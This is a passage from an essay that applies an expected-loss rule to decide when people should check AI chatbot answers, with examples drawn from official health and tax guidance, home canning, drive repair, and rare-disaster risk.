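Official advice usually considers the possible harm first. Healthdirect, which the Australian government funds, tells people not to rely on AI for emergencies, diagnosis or treatment decisions, but suggests using it to explain medical terms and prepare questions for a doctor. Mayo Clinic's *Can you trust AI for health advice?* similarly recommends treating AI as a research assistant, not a healthcare professional.

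The University of Birmingham's *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots* announces an international project to write a more detailed guide, on the grounds that people now have to tell good advice from bad without help. According to Digital Health Insights, the group has provisionally identified three "red lines": entering personally identifiable information, using chatbots in medical emergencies, and calculating medication doses with them.

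The decision rule leads to much the same red lines. In an emergency, there is little time to notice a mistake, which could be fatal, and an ambulance service is a better source of instructions. A patient may not recognise a wrong dose before it does harm, and a pharmacist can often check the dose in a few minutes. A ban on using chatbots for such tasks therefore saves people from having to apply the rule under stress.

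However, advice that covers broad categories can be too strict. "Treatment decisions" include what to do about a blister as well as a tumour. If the free nurse line answers quickly, an Australian with a blister loses very little by following the ban. Someone without such a service may do better with a chatbot's answer than with a guess, as Wachter's comparison suggests.

Tax advice leaves more room for AI. Szmajda, who is deputy director of Australia's National AI Centre, recommends it for sorting receipts, explaining terms and spotting missing records. His five questions before lodging a return ask whether the taxpayer has:

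- kept personal details out of AI tools
- traced every claim to official information or a registered tax agent
- made sure that everything reflects Australian rules
- checked the final figures
- spoken to a professional about anything complex.

These questions cover several of the seven conditions without using numbers. Tracing the claims checks them against an independent source, and the question about Australian rules covers a fact the AI may have got wrong. The questions would be less suitable for a recipe, because tracing every claim would take longer than cooking the meal. Szmajda also reminds taxpayers that they remain responsible for their return even if they used AI.

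In the US, the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024, updated January 2026) likewise warns that AI may not answer complex tax questions accurately. But a taxpayer may not realise that a question is complex, because it can sound simple, like the refund question that IRS employees so often got wrong.

The red lines in official advice are based on the stakes, so they treat a well-supported recommendation and a guess alike. The reliance certificate does assess the particular answer, but it leaves out the stakes. Under both approaches, a confident tone is not a reason to accept an answer. Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?* tells users not to judge an answer by its tone, and the confident recommendations about concert tickets show why.

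### Can beginners use the rule?

One objection is that beginners can't estimate q or d. Someone who has never recovered files from a drive doesn't know whether the chance of a critical failure is 2% or 30%.

The decision is often the same whether q is low or high. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, worth about $3.30 at $20 an hour. In the photograph example, raising q from 2% to 30% raises the value of the check from about $11 to $168, so the check is worth making throughout that range. For the recipe, the same change raises the value from 7 cents to about $1, which is always less than the check costs. When a check's value is close to its cost, a wrong decision matters less because the two choices have similar expected costs.

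Beginners can also use pessimistic figures, such as a 30% chance of failure and no chance of noticing it. The recipe check is then worth $2.10, or about six minutes of the cook's time. If these figures overstate the risk, the cook wastes only a few minutes, and checking was still the right choice for the owner of the photographs.

The objection is stronger for L. The owner of the drive may not know that a repair command can destroy files, and so may estimate the possible loss at a few minutes. It helps to ask the chatbot which steps are irreversible and what the worst result of each would be, but the answer may be incomplete. This is a good reason for chatbots to mark dangerous steps without being asked, and for public bodies to publish lists of tasks that are more dangerous than they look.

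Judging a whole procedure by reading it takes expertise the user lacks, but many useful checks are much narrower. For example, Oklahoma State University Extension explains that jams and most fruits can generally be canned in a boiling water bath, but vegetables, soups and meats need a pressure canner because boiling water doesn't get hot enough. A beginner can check an AI's recipe against that rule without knowing any microbiology.

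This check might still miss a wrong processing time or jar size, and either can affect safety. The beginner would do better to use a complete recipe from a tested source, such as the US Department of Agriculture's canning guide. It costs no more than the chatbot's recipe and is much more likely to be safe, so the chatbot fails the condition about better sources.

When there is no tested source and no check that the user can carry out, r is zero, and the user can only go ahead or get help from someone who knows the task. A beginner can use the rule to decide when expertise is worth paying for, but is still at a disadvantage.

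### Rare disasters and shared errors

Expected loss doesn't show whether a risk includes a small chance of disaster. A 20% chance of losing $100 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $2 million both have an expected loss of $20. Many people would accept the first but not the second, especially if the $2 million represented a death.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by setting two limits. Their program goes ahead only if the expected loss is low enough and the chance of severe harm is also below a fixed limit. A user can't measure such a small chance, but can approximate the second limit with a few simple rules:

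- In an emergency, call the emergency number before consulting a chatbot.
- Before an irreversible step, make a copy or take a photograph if it would help to restore things.
- Find the irreversible step in a manual, an official page or a tested recipe, and make sure that it fits the case.
- If no such source confirms the step, and a mistake could kill someone or destroy something irreplaceable, leave it to a qualified person.

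People who follow these rules will sometimes consult a professional when the chatbot was right, but they won't have to estimate tiny probabilities. The unnecessary consultations are a fairly small drawback because most everyday procedures have few steps of this kind.

Developers have an even stronger reason to care about rare disasters. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 200 million daily how-to requests led to a serious injury, each user would face a tiny risk, but about 200 people would be hurt every day. So developers may have good reason to include a warning even if looking it up wouldn't be worth one user's time.

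The last objection is to the most convenient check, asking a second AI, which may share the first one's mistake and is especially poor at noticing missing steps. If a second chatbot caught only 10% to 15% of the failures in the photograph example, as AI reviewers did with entries missing from answer keys, the check would be worth $8 to $12 instead of $56. Asking takes a minute or two, so it would still pass the test. But about $70 of the original $80 expected loss would remain, so the owner should still read the manual before running the repair command, even if both chatbots recommend it.
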